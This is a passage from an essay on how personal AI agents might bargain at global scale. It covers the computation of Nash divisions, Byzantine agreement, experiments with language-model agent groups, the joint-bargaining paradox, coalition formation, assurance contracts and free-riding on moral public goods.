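Phone networks already use this method. A 3G base station can serve only one phone at a time, and Vazirani reports that many stations used Qualcomm chips that divided the time among phones by solving Eisenberg and Gale's problem. Some users got very poor service, so engineers tried guaranteeing each user a minimum, which works like a disagreement point. The software then became unstable because it had to divide by gains that could be close to zero. Sometimes no split can beat everyone's disagreement point, and Vazirani's algorithm checks for this first.

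In *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) solved a version with ten million buyers, who could also keep some of their money. It took 232 seconds on one graphics chip and 34 seconds on eight. If the work grows in proportion to the number of buyers, eight billion would take eight such chips about seven and a half hours, although the data would have to be spread over many more chips. The valuations were random, and real ones may make the problem harder.

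Computing a global Nash division is already close to practical when goods are divisible and preferences are simple. The problem is easy in that case because it is convex, but it may not be convex when goods are indivisible or worth more together.

### Limits that moved in October 2026

Some results about the difficulty of computation rest on unproven assumptions, and one of the most popular, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a computer looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refuted it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithms' running time as 2 to a power that grows only slightly more slowly than the number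 of variables.

This does not affect most of the limits in this section. Nisan and Segal counted messages, so no discovery about computing speed can change their result. Deng and Papadimitriou's result assumes only that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. No one has proved or disproved this assumption.

The refutation does affect some more precise claims about games. In 2015, for example, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that finding a nearly best equilibrium in a two-player game takes more than polynomial time. Brunner and colleagues show that many such results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, if an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, is true.

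The new algorithms also won't speed up any real negotiation, because they could help only with puzzles whose size far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 2²⁶⁶. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that no algorithm of the same kind as Anthropic's would help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

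### Agents that crash or lie

After the agents have found a deal, they all need the same record of it. Some may crash, and dishonest ones may tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call this problem *Byzantine agreement*. In 1985, Dolev and Reischuk proved that if a protocol makes no random choices and must withstand f faulty agents, the agents may have to send about (f/2)² messages. This is because an agent that hears from only a few others can be cut off if they are all faulty. If a tenth of eight billion agents were faulty, the agents might have to send about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ messages, or 20 million each.

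About twenty-five years later, King and Saia used randomness to get around this. In their protocol, small random committees settle on an answer, and every agent then checks it with a random sample of others. Liars can't predict whom an agent will ask, so they can't arrange to fill its sample. The protocol works with high probability if somewhat less than a third of the agents are faulty, and the number of bits each agent sends grows roughly with the square root of the population. For eight billion agents the square root is about 90,000, although each agent would send some multiple of that many bits.

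A single hub needs far fewer messages, but everyone has to trust it, because a dishonest hub could send each person a different version of the deal. Byzantine agreement gives the agents a common record without having to trust a hub. It doesn't show whether the deal is good or make people keep to it.

The agents may also disagree about facts, such as how likely a distant planet is to have life. Aaronson (2005) showed that two honest, rational agents who start from the same prior beliefs can probably come to within a small margin of each other by exchanging a number of bits of the order of one over the margin squared. For a margin of five percentage points, that is a few hundred bits, however much each agent knows. Nayebi (2025) studied many agents who must agree on many objectives and may start from different beliefs. When there are enough agents or objectives, the agents face a communication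 burden that no amount of computing power can remove.

Aaronson's result is encouraging for agents that share a model and therefore many of its beliefs. But it only covers beliefs, and a Preserver and a Settler can agree on all the facts about a planet and still want different things done with it.

### What groups of language models have managed

Experiments with real language models have involved far smaller groups. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put 24 to 200 agents in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored if their names matched. No agent could see the whole group, yet the groups settled on shared names. A small minority that kept insisting on another name could eventually change the whole group's choice. Bargaining over values is harder than this kind of coordination, in which any shared choice suits everyone.

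*AgentsNet*, a 2025 test by Grötschla and colleagues, gave agents problems such as electing a leader or reaching consensus when each could talk only to its neighbours in a network. The best models did well in small networks but worse as the networks grew, up to 100 agents. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones may do well in larger networks.

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, suggests why size might cause trouble. When an agent passes work to another, it has to summarise what it knows, and the summary may leave out something important or present a guess as a fact. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising agents, and also recorded real language models doing work such as legal review and software repair. Arrangements copied from human organisations often did worse when they added these handoffs, while agents that worked from a shared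 record did better. In a tree that connects billions of people, every level adds another handoff, which can pass on a numerical total exactly but might distort a description of someone's religious commitments.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) recommends contacting fewer agents. In a simulation with eight candidates and no real language models, a rule that added an agent only if it was worth its cost achieved 99.5 percent of the best possible result, using about two agents on average. Having all eight talk to each other achieved 38.8 percent. The rule did much worse, as low as 66 percent, when estimates of the agents' value were noisy or when agents were worth more in combination. Contacting only a few agents is sensible in software, but in a negotiation it would leave most people without a say.

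Even an experiment with a thousand agents would have only one agent for every eight million people in the world. The theory therefore supports the possibility of a global agreement better than the experiments do, but mainly for deals that agents can reduce to prices and totals.

### When does a hub become a group agent?

A hub that applies a published formula, such as Nash's, to reports from billions of personal agents can look like one enormous group agent, but it has no aims of its own. Anyone with the same reports could repeat the calculation and get the same answer. A group agent, by contrast, has to use judgement on its members' behalf, for example about which concession to offer first or when to walk away.

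The hub can also let everyone keep the right to refuse, as Krier's bargaining clubs do. But if a club's members agree in advance to accept whatever the software negotiates, the club becomes much more like a group agent.

A tree can cross this line without anyone intending it. Suppose one computer collects the wishes of the six Preservers. If it passes on each member's position, the Settlers' agents can still make the two moderates an offer. If it reports only that the Preservers want the land kept wild, it settles a disagreement inside the community, and the negotiation no longer reflects the moderates' willingness to compromise. Grouping people at random, or by where they live, would make summaries less likely to treat people who share a value as if they all agreed, though any summary can leave out minorities.

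The two arrangements can also lead to different deals even if each person's wishes stay the same, because Nash's rule treats the ten people as ten parties if they report to a hub and as two if each side sends a group agent.

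## Does bargaining as one bloc win a larger share?

Under Nash's rule, people who bargain as one bloc can win less than they would alone, because the bloc counts as one party. People who join a union or a political alliance usually expect to win more.

For the ten people from the first section, nothing happens to the land without everyone's consent, and everyone's disagreement point is zero. Each party then gets an equal share, and a bloc divides its share equally among its members.

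| Who merges | Parties | Land kept wild | Each Preserver gets | Each Settler gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 6/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Only the Preservers | 5 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| Only the Settlers | 7 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 1/28 |
| Both sides | 2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/8 |

If the Settlers stay separate, the Preservers lose two thirds of their land by merging. If the Settlers have already merged, the Preservers lose about two fifths. The Settlers also do better bargaining separately, whatever the Preservers do. Economists call this the *joint-bargaining paradox*, in which people can win less by bargaining as one party than by bargaining separately. John Harsanyi described it in a 1977 book.

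The result is the same if people care about the total amount of wild or settled land and not about their own plots. Let w be the share of land that stays wild, and suppose every Preserver enjoys all of it while every Settler enjoys all the rest. Ten separate parties maximise w⁶ × (1 − w)⁴, which peaks at w = 0.6. If the Preservers merge, their gain enters the product only once, so the product becomes w × (1 − w)⁴, which peaks at w = 0.2.

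The paradox also does not depend on one particular formula. In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) studied a version of Nash's rule for people in blocs. It raises each person's gain to the power of one over the size of their bloc, so a bloc of six has no more weight than a single person. Economists had independently arrived at this rule in two earlier papers, one by listing properties that a reasonable division should have and the other by modelling the offers and refusals. Bergantiños and colleagues proved that five other solutions, devised by game theorists for a wider class of games, reduce to the same rule when everyone's consent is needed.

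One of their derivations gets this result by assuming that when a single unit needs everyone's consent, every bloc should receive the same total, whatever its size. Anyone who thinks a bloc of six should get more than a bloc of four will reject that assumption.

### The right to talk

The formula doesn't explain why a bloc should be so weak. The economists Chae and Heidhues argued that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" and get one in return. Vidal-Puga (2005) takes up this explanation in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, modeling a right to talk as a chance to make a proposal.

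Suppose a computer picks one party at random to propose a division of the land, and everyone else must accept it. If anyone refuses, there is a 10 percent chance that the proposer walks out, which leaves everybody with nothing. Otherwise the computer picks again. With ten separate parties, each can expect a tenth of the land. A party will therefore accept 0.09 now, because refusing would give it a 90 percent chance of getting 0.1. The proposer offers 0.09 to each of the other nine and keeps 0.19. Proposing is worth an extra 0.1, and each party proposes a tenth of the time.

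If the Preservers merge, they propose 20% of the time instead of 60%, and their average share falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In this game a party's average share always equals its chance of proposing, whatever the risk of a walkout. Vidal-Puga therefore changes only the selection rule, so that the computer picks a bloc's proposal with a probability proportional to the bloc's size. The merged Preservers then still propose 60% of the time, and their average share of the land returns to 0.6, which removes the paradox.

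Members can also keep their rights to talk by merging only partially. Imai points out in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the paradox arises only if a bloc has to act as a single player. In earlier work with Watanabe, Imai let people sign binding contracts to share whatever they won while still bargaining individually. Everyone joined one coalition, and the shares were the same as with no coalition. That result assumes each extra dollar is worth as much to people as the last.

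Pooling can raise or lower a group's share, depending on how the group does it. In Imai's example, one bargainer values every extra dollar equally. The other two value each extra dollar less as they get more, which makes them readier to settle. If the three bargain separately, the first gets half the money and the other two get a quarter each. If the two cautious bargainers send one representative, their combined share falls from a half to a third. If they instead both keep bargaining, but sign a contract that pays one of them disproportionately more as their joint winnings rise, the pair wins two thirds, because that person now has as much reason to hold out as the first bargainer.

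Personal agents could write such contracts in moments, so a value community could pool what it wins without having a group agent bargain for it. A lone bargainer has no partner to sign one with, though Imai suggests that bringing in a third party might have the same effect. But these contracts work by making a bargainer more stubborn, so if every community used them, the advantages might cancel out and leave everyone stubborn.

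### When outsiders can choose whom to deal with

Each of the ten people can block the deal, so the six Preservers never compete with one another. But an outsider often needs only some members to agree. A developer may need only one of two possible sites, and a government may need only a few more votes. Members who bargain separately then undercut each other, and merging prevents this.

Bargaining as one bloc can raise a group's share under the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over every possible order of arrival. Suppose an employer needs only one of two workers to produce one unit of profit. In two of the six possible orders, the employer arrives first, the next worker adds the whole unit, and the last adds nothing. In the other four, a worker is already there when the employer arrives, so the employer adds the unit. The employer therefore gets 2/3, and each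 worker gets 1/6. If the workers form a union that arrives as one party, whichever party comes second adds the unit, so the union gets 1/2, or 1/4 per worker.

If the job needs both workers, whoever arrives last adds the unit, so the employer and the two workers each get 1/3. A union would still get 1/2, or only 1/4 per worker.

| | Each worker, bargaining alone | Each worker, in a union |
|---|---|---|
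| Either worker can do the job (*substitutes*) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| The job needs both workers (*complements*) | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model where a firm must reach agreements with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups choose to form one union if they are substitutes and two if they are complements. *Multi-union Bargaining* shows that the unions' choice can reduce everyone's combined payoff. When the groups are complements, separate unions lead the firm to employ too few workers of both kinds, yet the unions still prefer to stay apart.

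*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives a general test for whether two parties should merge. The test is based on how much more the two add together than the sum of what each would add alone, first without an outsider and then with one. Merging helps the two parties if the outsider's presence lowers this figure, and hurts them if it raises it.

Without the employer, the workers produce nothing together or apart, so the figure is 0. If the employer is present and the job needs only one worker, each worker adds 1 alone and the pair also adds only 1, so the figure falls to −1 and a union gains. If the job needs both workers, each adds nothing alone and the pair adds 1, so the figure rises to +1 and a union loses. Segal (2000), an earlier version of the paper, describes a merger as a proxy agreement in which one player always brings the other along.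 That description also fits a group agent and its members reasonably well.

Rival value communities can be substitutes or complements. Suppose the Settlers want to open a region that two religions hold sacred, each for its own reasons. If the law requires both religions to consent, they are complements, and a joint negotiator would win less than two separate ones. If the Settlers need only one religion's support to win a public vote, the religions are substitutes, and the Settlers can play them off against each other. An agreement about the far future that aims to include everyone makes communities complements, like the two workers who are both needed. But if a strong alliance decides it needs only enough partners to outmatch everyone else, the remaining communities will have to compete for a place in it.

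Both sides did best by bargaining separately when a deal required unanimity and every party counted equally, but majority voting can reverse that advice. Suppose that any six of the ten people can decide what happens to all the land. By the Shapley value, six separate Preservers can expect 60 percent of it and four separate Settlers 40 percent. If only the Settlers merge, their four votes complete a majority whenever they join after two, three, four or five of the Preservers. This happens four times in seven, so their expected share rises to 57 percent. If the Preservers merge, they have six votes and control everything. Both sides therefore gain by merging, and each has reason to do so before the other does.

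### What a bloc can do without a deal

A bloc can also gain if merging improves its disagreement point. If the six Preservers could jointly occupy and defend part of the land, they would lose less if talks broke down. But against four separate Settlers, they would have to be able to hold half the land by themselves to make up for the rights to talk they lost by merging. Nash's rule would then give them that half plus a fifth of the rest, or six tenths in total, the same share they could win by bargaining separately.

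Members may need to trust one another to do something useful together. In an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis (2003), which Vidal-Puga analyses, two people consider bargaining as one party with a third. Each of the two can get 1 alone. If everyone has full information, they can get 2.5 together without the third person, which is 0.5 more than they would get separately. Bargaining as one party then raises each member's share from about 1.22 to 1.25.

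If each of the two has private information, neither can rely on what the other reports, and together they can get only 2, no more than they could get separately. Bargaining as one party now lowers each member's share slightly, from about 1.14 to 1.13. Segal's test leads to the same conclusions. With full information, the pair gains 0.5 by cooperating without the third person and 0.125 by cooperating once the third person is involved. With private information, the first gain falls to zero and the second stays at 0.125.

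These are small changes in one constructed example, but they give a community a reason to sort out what its members want before it merges. A congregation has leverage if it could run its own nature reserve should the talks fail, though it may not have that option if its members conceal how much they would contribute. The rule for making proposals also matters. With Vidal-Puga's size-weighted proposals, each member of the pair gains about 0.03 by merging, whether or not their information is private.

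### Several deals at once

A value community may have to bargain in many places at once, with a different landowner or government in each. Chae and Heidhues studied this kind of bargaining in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, using a case from American television. A 1992 law let broadcasters demand payment from the cable companies that carried their signals. Cable companies in different towns shared no customers, so it was unclear why merging should help them.

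Chae and Heidhues give two reasons why a merged company might win a larger share. When it negotiates in one town, it can fall back on its income from the other if talks fail. Its two owners can also share the loss from a breakdown, which lets both bargain harder. Both reasons depend on how people feel about risk, and the gains appear only under certain conditions. A conservation movement with agreements in a thousand river valleys could similarly withstand losing one of them, while someone who cares about a single valley might accept a poor offer.

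The merged company in this model still negotiates with each broadcaster separately. If the other side is also a single party, merging may put both deals at risk in one negotiation. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (Berninghaus, Güth and Keser, 1999) tested that case with 144 students at the University of Karlsruhe.

Each student played one of three roles for twenty rounds. If X and Y both voted to merge, they bargained with Z over 194 points and split what they won equally. Otherwise, each bargained with Z over 97 points. In every negotiation, each side entered a demand and a lower "bottom line". If the demands fitted within the total, each side got its demand. If only the bottom lines fitted, each side got its bottom line. If neither fitted, each side got a fixed number of points. Y got 24 and X got none, so Y had less to lose if a negotiation failed. A merged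 XY got 36, and Z got 11 for each of the two deals.

Nash's rule predicts that merging would raise X's earnings from 43 to 52 points but lower Y's from 55 to 52, so Y should refuse. X did vote to merge more often than Y, 77 percent of the time compared with 51 percent, and 40 percent of all bargaining was joint. Neither gained significantly from merging. X earned about 1 point more per round and Y about 2 points less. Z lost almost 15 points, more than twice the predicted 6.

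Talks failed 23 percent of the time when X and Y merged and 12 percent when they didn't. Merging reduced the three players' combined total by about 16 points a round, and nearly all of the loss fell on Z. *Unity suggests strength* (2003), the published version of the study, attributes Z's loss to the more frequent breakdowns, and the breakdowns to the merged side's higher ambitions.

The players who voted to merge also asked for more. The experiment doesn't show whether merging makes people tougher or tougher people prefer to merge, though Berninghaus and colleagues favour the second explanation. The same selection may occur when a community sets up a group agent, if its most determined members are the keenest to have one. *Decentralized versus collective bargaining* (Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler, 2002) reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, with only two possible contracts,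 participants responded sensibly to their strategic position but not in the way Nash's rule predicts. Models that predict exactly how much a bloc will gain or lose therefore deserve some caution, at least when people are bargaining.

### Who speaks for the bloc

So far we have treated a bloc as a single player. Real blocs have members who want different things, and the way they approve a deal affects how much the bloc wins.

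In an early model by Sethi and Yoo (2020), two groups make alternating offers, and the smaller group can extract more. But in their later paper, *Group bargaining* (2024), a group's total depends on how many members must approve the deal, not on the group's size, and a higher threshold brings in more. Under the same ratification rule, six Preservers would win no more in total than four Settlers, so each Preserver would get less. This is close to what Nash's rule gives when both sides merge.

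The Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates the threshold with a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of senators could approve it, Canada would need to offer something to only 26 of the 50 states. With a two-thirds rule, it has to satisfy 34. A higher threshold reduces competition among states that fear being left out, and it makes the division among the states more equal.

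Delegation has the opposite effect. If a small committee negotiates for the group, the members outside it know they can't shape a better deal, so they settle for less, and the other side can offer less overall. In 1944 the United States gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which California's farmers used, in exchange for more from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use. The Senate had left important parts of the negotiation to its Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman came from Texas. The treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could play one state against another.

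A group agent is a delegate, but it need not cause the loss in Sethi and Yoo's model. That loss arises because the delegates look after themselves, whereas an AI agent could give every member's wishes equal weight. The danger returns if a few members write its instructions. A community could guard against this by requiring a large majority of its members to ratify each deal. That should also strengthen its bargaining position, as long as the threshold isn't so high that single members can hold out. Sethi and Yoo assume a fixed surplus and don't consider that members may hide what a deal is worth to them, the behavior that makes unanimity so dangerous in Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem.

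Disagreement inside a bloc can also make it more aggressive. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023), a group repeatedly makes offers to an outsider without knowing the minimum the outsider would accept. Suppose that minimum is equally likely to be 2 or 6. A member who values the deal at 12 does best to offer 6, which guarantees a gain of 6, because offering 2 would succeed only half the time, for an average gain of 5. A member who values the deal at 8 does better to offer 2, for an average gain of 3, because offering 6 would gain only 2.

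Once the group knows the outsider's minimum, its members agree, since they all want to offer exactly that. A tough offer helps the group learn the minimum. A member who might be outvoted later therefore has an extra reason to favour a tough offer now, and Anesi and Buisseret show that every member favours more aggressive offers than they would if bargaining alone. They connect this with experiments in which groups bargain more aggressively than individuals, which researchers have usually attributed to psychology.

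In the model's second stage, members who badly want a deal see that this aggression might wreck it. They may be too few to win a vote, but they can hand authority to a colleague who is taking that risk only for fear of losing influence. That colleague would make the generous offer if their control were secure. As the group repeats this kind of bargain, it moves from majority rule to one person controlling all its offers.

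The outcome depends on members being able to revise their voting rules as they go. A community could slow the drift by fixing the rules in advance or making them hard to change, but it would then have to live with the tougher offers. With personal agents, nobody can outvote the owner, so this reason for aggression doesn't arise.

### Counting persons or counting parties

A platform for AI bargaining needs explicit rules for who may make proposals, how often, and whose refusal counts. Human negotiators usually leave these vague. The rules can apply to each person or to each party, and either choice gives people a reason to change how they group themselves.

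If every party counts equally, people can gain by splitting into more parties. Suppose one of the ten people registers ten agents and passes them off as separate individuals. There are now nineteen parties, and that person gets ten nineteenths of the land, more than everyone else combined. An honest movement would also have a reason to split into sects with nearly identical beliefs. A platform that counts parties equally would need to know which agents belong to the same person and decide when two communities are really one.

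Weighting parties by size removes this temptation. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) shows that a few reasonable-looking conditions narrow the options to a family of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent of zero or more. With an exponent of zero, every party counts the same, and the merged Preservers and Settlers each get half the land. With an exponent of one, every person counts the same, and the Preservers get 60 percent. An exponent of one half gives them about 55 percent. A bloc whose consent is necessary wins less than its members would separately if the exponent is below one, and more if it is above one.

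Counting persons gives blocs a reason to pad their membership. In Vidal-Puga's example, two people must agree on how to divide one unit and would normally get half each. One of them then joins with a third person who contributes nothing to any deal. With size-weighted proposals, the pair gets two thirds of the unit. The newcomer keeps only one twelfth, which leaves the original bargainer with seven twelfths. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that having to check with a spouse can strengthen a negotiator's position, because the other side has two people to convince. On a platform with millions of agents, though, the result seems more likely to encourage blocs to recruit members who don't care about the cause.

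Size weighting also makes merging more attractive. In the example of the employer and two workers, Vidal-Puga's rule gives a union two thirds of the profit, or 1/3 for each worker. If both workers are needed, each would get 1/3 without merging, so merging doesn't change their shares. If either worker could replace the other, each would get only 1/6 by bargaining separately, so merging doubles their shares. People who would be better served by their own agents may therefore join blocs to avoid a disadvantage when bargaining against other blocs.

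One way to limit these effects is to give each verified person a weight of one, which they can lend to a bloc and later take back. Someone who belongs to both a temple and a conservation movement could lend half to each, instead of being counted in full by both. Splitting a community or inventing members would then add no weight. People could still accept payment to lend their weight to a cause they don't care about, as people sell votes. And if a majority can decide for everyone, people have a reason to merge however the weights are divided, because the side that first gathers six votes out of ten can ignore the other four.

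## Would personal agents form the coalitions that shared goals need?

A bloc has to form before it can bargain, and each member may prefer to leave that to the others. When the six Preservers and four Settlers bargained separately over land that every Preserver enjoys, 60 percent of it stayed wild. If one Preserver stays out and the other nine people bargain, Nash's rule keeps only about 56 percent wild. The Settlers might offer that person something worth more than the roughly 4 percentage points of wild land lost by staying out. With six million Preservers and four million Settlers, one person's absence would reduce the wild share by only about 0.000004 percentage points, so almost any offer would be worth taking.

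Economists call this *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. The wild land is a *moral public good*, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that exists for all of them whether or not they help pay for it. Personal agents could easily find one another and draft a contract to fund it, but their owners may still not want them to sign.

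### A thousandfold gain

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how much could be at stake. A million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy put to private use a thousand times as much as one put to shared use, and cares nothing for other people's private projects.

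Suppose a million people each control one galaxy. If they all use their galaxies for their private wishes, each person gets 1 unit of value. If they all build the shared good, each galaxy is worth a thousandth as much to each person, but everyone benefits from all million galaxies, so each person gets 1,000. A person who keeps a private galaxy while the other 999,999 build the shared good gets 1,000.999. Keeping the private galaxy is the better choice whatever the others do, so unless they can bind one another, all million people end up with 1.

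Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that poverty distressed him, that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid, and that people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did. The scale of the possible gains is new. If two people have one galaxy each, and twice the resources are always twice as good to them, a hybrid good that pleases both can at most double what each gets, whereas the gains from a shared good keep growing with the number of people who value it.

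In this example, a community of more than 1,000 people that could decide for all its members would build the shared good without a deal with outsiders. If 5,000 members contributed their galaxies, each would get 5 instead of 1. A group agent could therefore build a shared good that 5,000 personal agents might not, if members couldn't withhold their galaxies.

These calculations assume that people never tire of either kind of good, but Forethought also tried other assumptions. If people spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods whatever those goods cost, coordination doesn't change how much they spend. Forethought notes that people today rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. If private wants are easy to satisfy, a single ruler may fund more of the shared good than a crowd would, because only one person's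 private wants have to be met first. In every case Forethought checked, coordination either raised spending on shared goods or left it unchanged, but spreading power more widely sometimes lowered it.

### Signing only if others sign

An *assurance contract* binds its signers only if enough people sign. If it requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal stops the project. Forethought objects that such a contract is brittle, since somebody may refuse out of irritation or the organiser may have misjudged what somebody wants. If each of 1,000 people independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of not signing for such a reason, the contract fails 63 percent of the time.

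With a lower threshold, the contract can survive some mistakes, but people can free-ride again. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and the shared good receives $900, with any further payments wasted. Every person then gets a benefit worth $9, including those who didn't sign. If fewer than 900 sign, nobody pays. Everyone decides without knowing what the others will do.

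A signature makes the difference only if exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign, and it then brings the signer a net $8. If 900 or more of the others sign, it costs $1 and achieves nothing. Suppose everyone signs with the same probability. People are willing to leave the choice to chance only if these two possibilities balance:

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign)

The number of other signers follows a binomial distribution with 999 trials, and the equation holds when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent. There is then a 3.7 percent chance that exactly 899 others sign, which gives signing an expected gain of about 30 cents, and about a 30 percent chance that 900 or more do, which gives it an expected cost of about 30 cents. The contract offers everyone $9 for $1, but it fails about 67 percent of the time because fewer than 900 of the thousand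 people sign. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs, because nobody expects anyone else to.

Larger populations help if people's values stay the same. The value of the contract to each person grows in proportion to the population, while the chance of casting the deciding signature shrinks only with its square root. Among 100 million people that chance is at most about 1 in 7,500. If they value a dollar of the shared good at a tenth of a cent, the contract is worth $90,000 to each of them, and Forethought finds that it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract is worth $900 to each and almost never succeeds. (Forethought puts the chance at 0.001 percent, but its equation gives about 0.1 percent.)

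### Rounds, refunds and rewritten values

These people choose without seeing one another's choices, but agents wouldn't have to. Forethought leaves open whether a procedure with several rounds could do better. In theory, a simple one does. Suppose the thousand agents answer in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers. The first 100 can refuse and count on the rest to sign. Any further refusal would end the project, so the remaining 900 all sign. The contract always succeeds, and 100 people free-ride.

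But everyone would want to be among the first 100. An owner later in the queue could provably order their agent to refuse no matter what, and if more than 100 owners did this, the contract would fail. The contract would also be as fragile as one that needs everyone, because a single mistake among the last 900 signers would end the project.

Forethought finds similar problems with other remedies. A *dominant assurance contract* pays signers a small sum if the project fails. This makes signing more attractive when failure is likely, but it doesn't stop people from free-riding in the hope that the project will succeed without them. *Quadratic funding* matches people's donations, so somebody has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some classes of single-round procedure, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes to a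 good open to all.

Forethought's deeper worry is that someone who expects an organiser to propose a deal could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then leave them out, since they would refuse to pay, and the others would fund the good without them. Everyone has the same reason to do this, and if everyone does, there is no deal. An organiser could promise in advance to approach everyone who had ever cared, but people could then race to change before the promise was made known. An owner who bargains through an agent could change the agent's instructions instead of their own mind.

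One proposal for reducing the temptation to free-ride is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, in which people treat their own choice as evidence about the choices of others who reason as they do, including beings too far away ever to contact. Someone who keeps a private galaxy then has to expect all similar reasoners to do the same. Personal agents could reason this way about each other, because millions of them might run on one model. But philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act, and an owner who wants to free-ride could tell an agent to ignore it.

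### Who comes to the table

The Coase theorem concerns people who are already bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, add an earlier stage where people decide whether to take part. Those who do then bargain, without transaction costs, over how much of a public good to provide. The model's outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient outcome no longer holds once there are even very small transaction costs.

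Even a small cost of meeting can stop a coalition from forming. In one example, a thousand people each value a marsh at $10, and saving it costs $1,995. At least 200 people must join to make this worthwhile for the group, since 199 would gain only $1,990 in total. If 201 came to the meeting, any one of them could leave and the rest would still pay, but if exactly 200 come, nobody can leave without losing the marsh. Each of the 200 then pays $9.975 for something worth $10, a gain of 2.5 cents, while the other 800 people gain $10 each. If coming to the meeting costs each person five cents, nobody comes, and the thousand people lose a marsh worth five times its price. Agents could make meetings cheaper, but the gain to each participant can also be smaller in larger groups.

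Hong and Lim (2016) had people play this two-stage game in the laboratory, and the results also fell short of full efficiency (*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*).

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a proposal to give every worker a bargaining agent. In its model, firms that replace workers with AI save on wages, but the workers spend less, which lowers sales at every firm. With ten firms, each keeps all its savings and bears a tenth of the sales lost to its layoffs. The workers' agents could bargain for severance pay, which would help a little. But most of the remaining harm falls on the owners of rival firms, who aren't part of that negotiation.

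A deal among firms would include the right people only if every firm joined. In an illustrative example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, ten firms acting separately each automate 66.5 percent of their tasks, although all ten would earn more if they all automated 35 percent. If five of them form a coalition, its members cut back to 52.5 percent and the others stay at 66.5. Everyone's profits rise, but the five outsiders gain two and a half times as much as the five members. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs, because automating is each firm's most profitable choice whatever the others do, even if they can negotiate at no cost.

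That conclusion depends partly on their view that firms can't observe one another's automation closely enough to write a binding contract. Agents that could inspect each other's records might solve this problem and prevent members from cheating, but there would still be an advantage to staying outside the coalition.

### The case for taxes

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm it does to other firms. Forethought also favours taxes. It imagines ten billion people with $10,000 each, who value private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. Left to themselves, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good. If each dollar a person contributes brings a dollar from every other person, they spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared good. Forethought therefore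 wants power spread widely, under governments that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for.

It doesn't expect reputation and social pressure to do the same job, since these work best in communities of hundreds or thousands. It also warns against a future of millions of independent territories, where nobody could make anyone pay. Personal agents that never accepted anything against their owners' wishes would create the same problem.

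Forethought acknowledges that taxes take money from people who don't value the good being funded, and that a minority's favourite good may get no funding. The argument for taxes is strongest for goods that nearly everyone values a little. Most voters will not pay for the upkeep of one faith's shrines on another planet, so the faithful need some way to tax themselves. A group agent that can collect dues is in effect a small government for one set of values. It can overcome free-riding among its members if they would lose something by leaving, but not among outsiders who share their values.

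### Side deals

A coalition around a widely shared good can also split into smaller coalitions that care more about something else. A footnote in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes ten people, each from a different nation. Each values copies of themselves at 1, their nation's glory at 0.8 and a universal good at 0.11. If each has one unit to spend, funding the universal good together gives everyone 1.1, more than the 1 they would each get by funding copies of themselves.

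Suppose there are twenty people, two from each nation. The universal good is now a better deal, but each person also has a compatriot to cooperate with.

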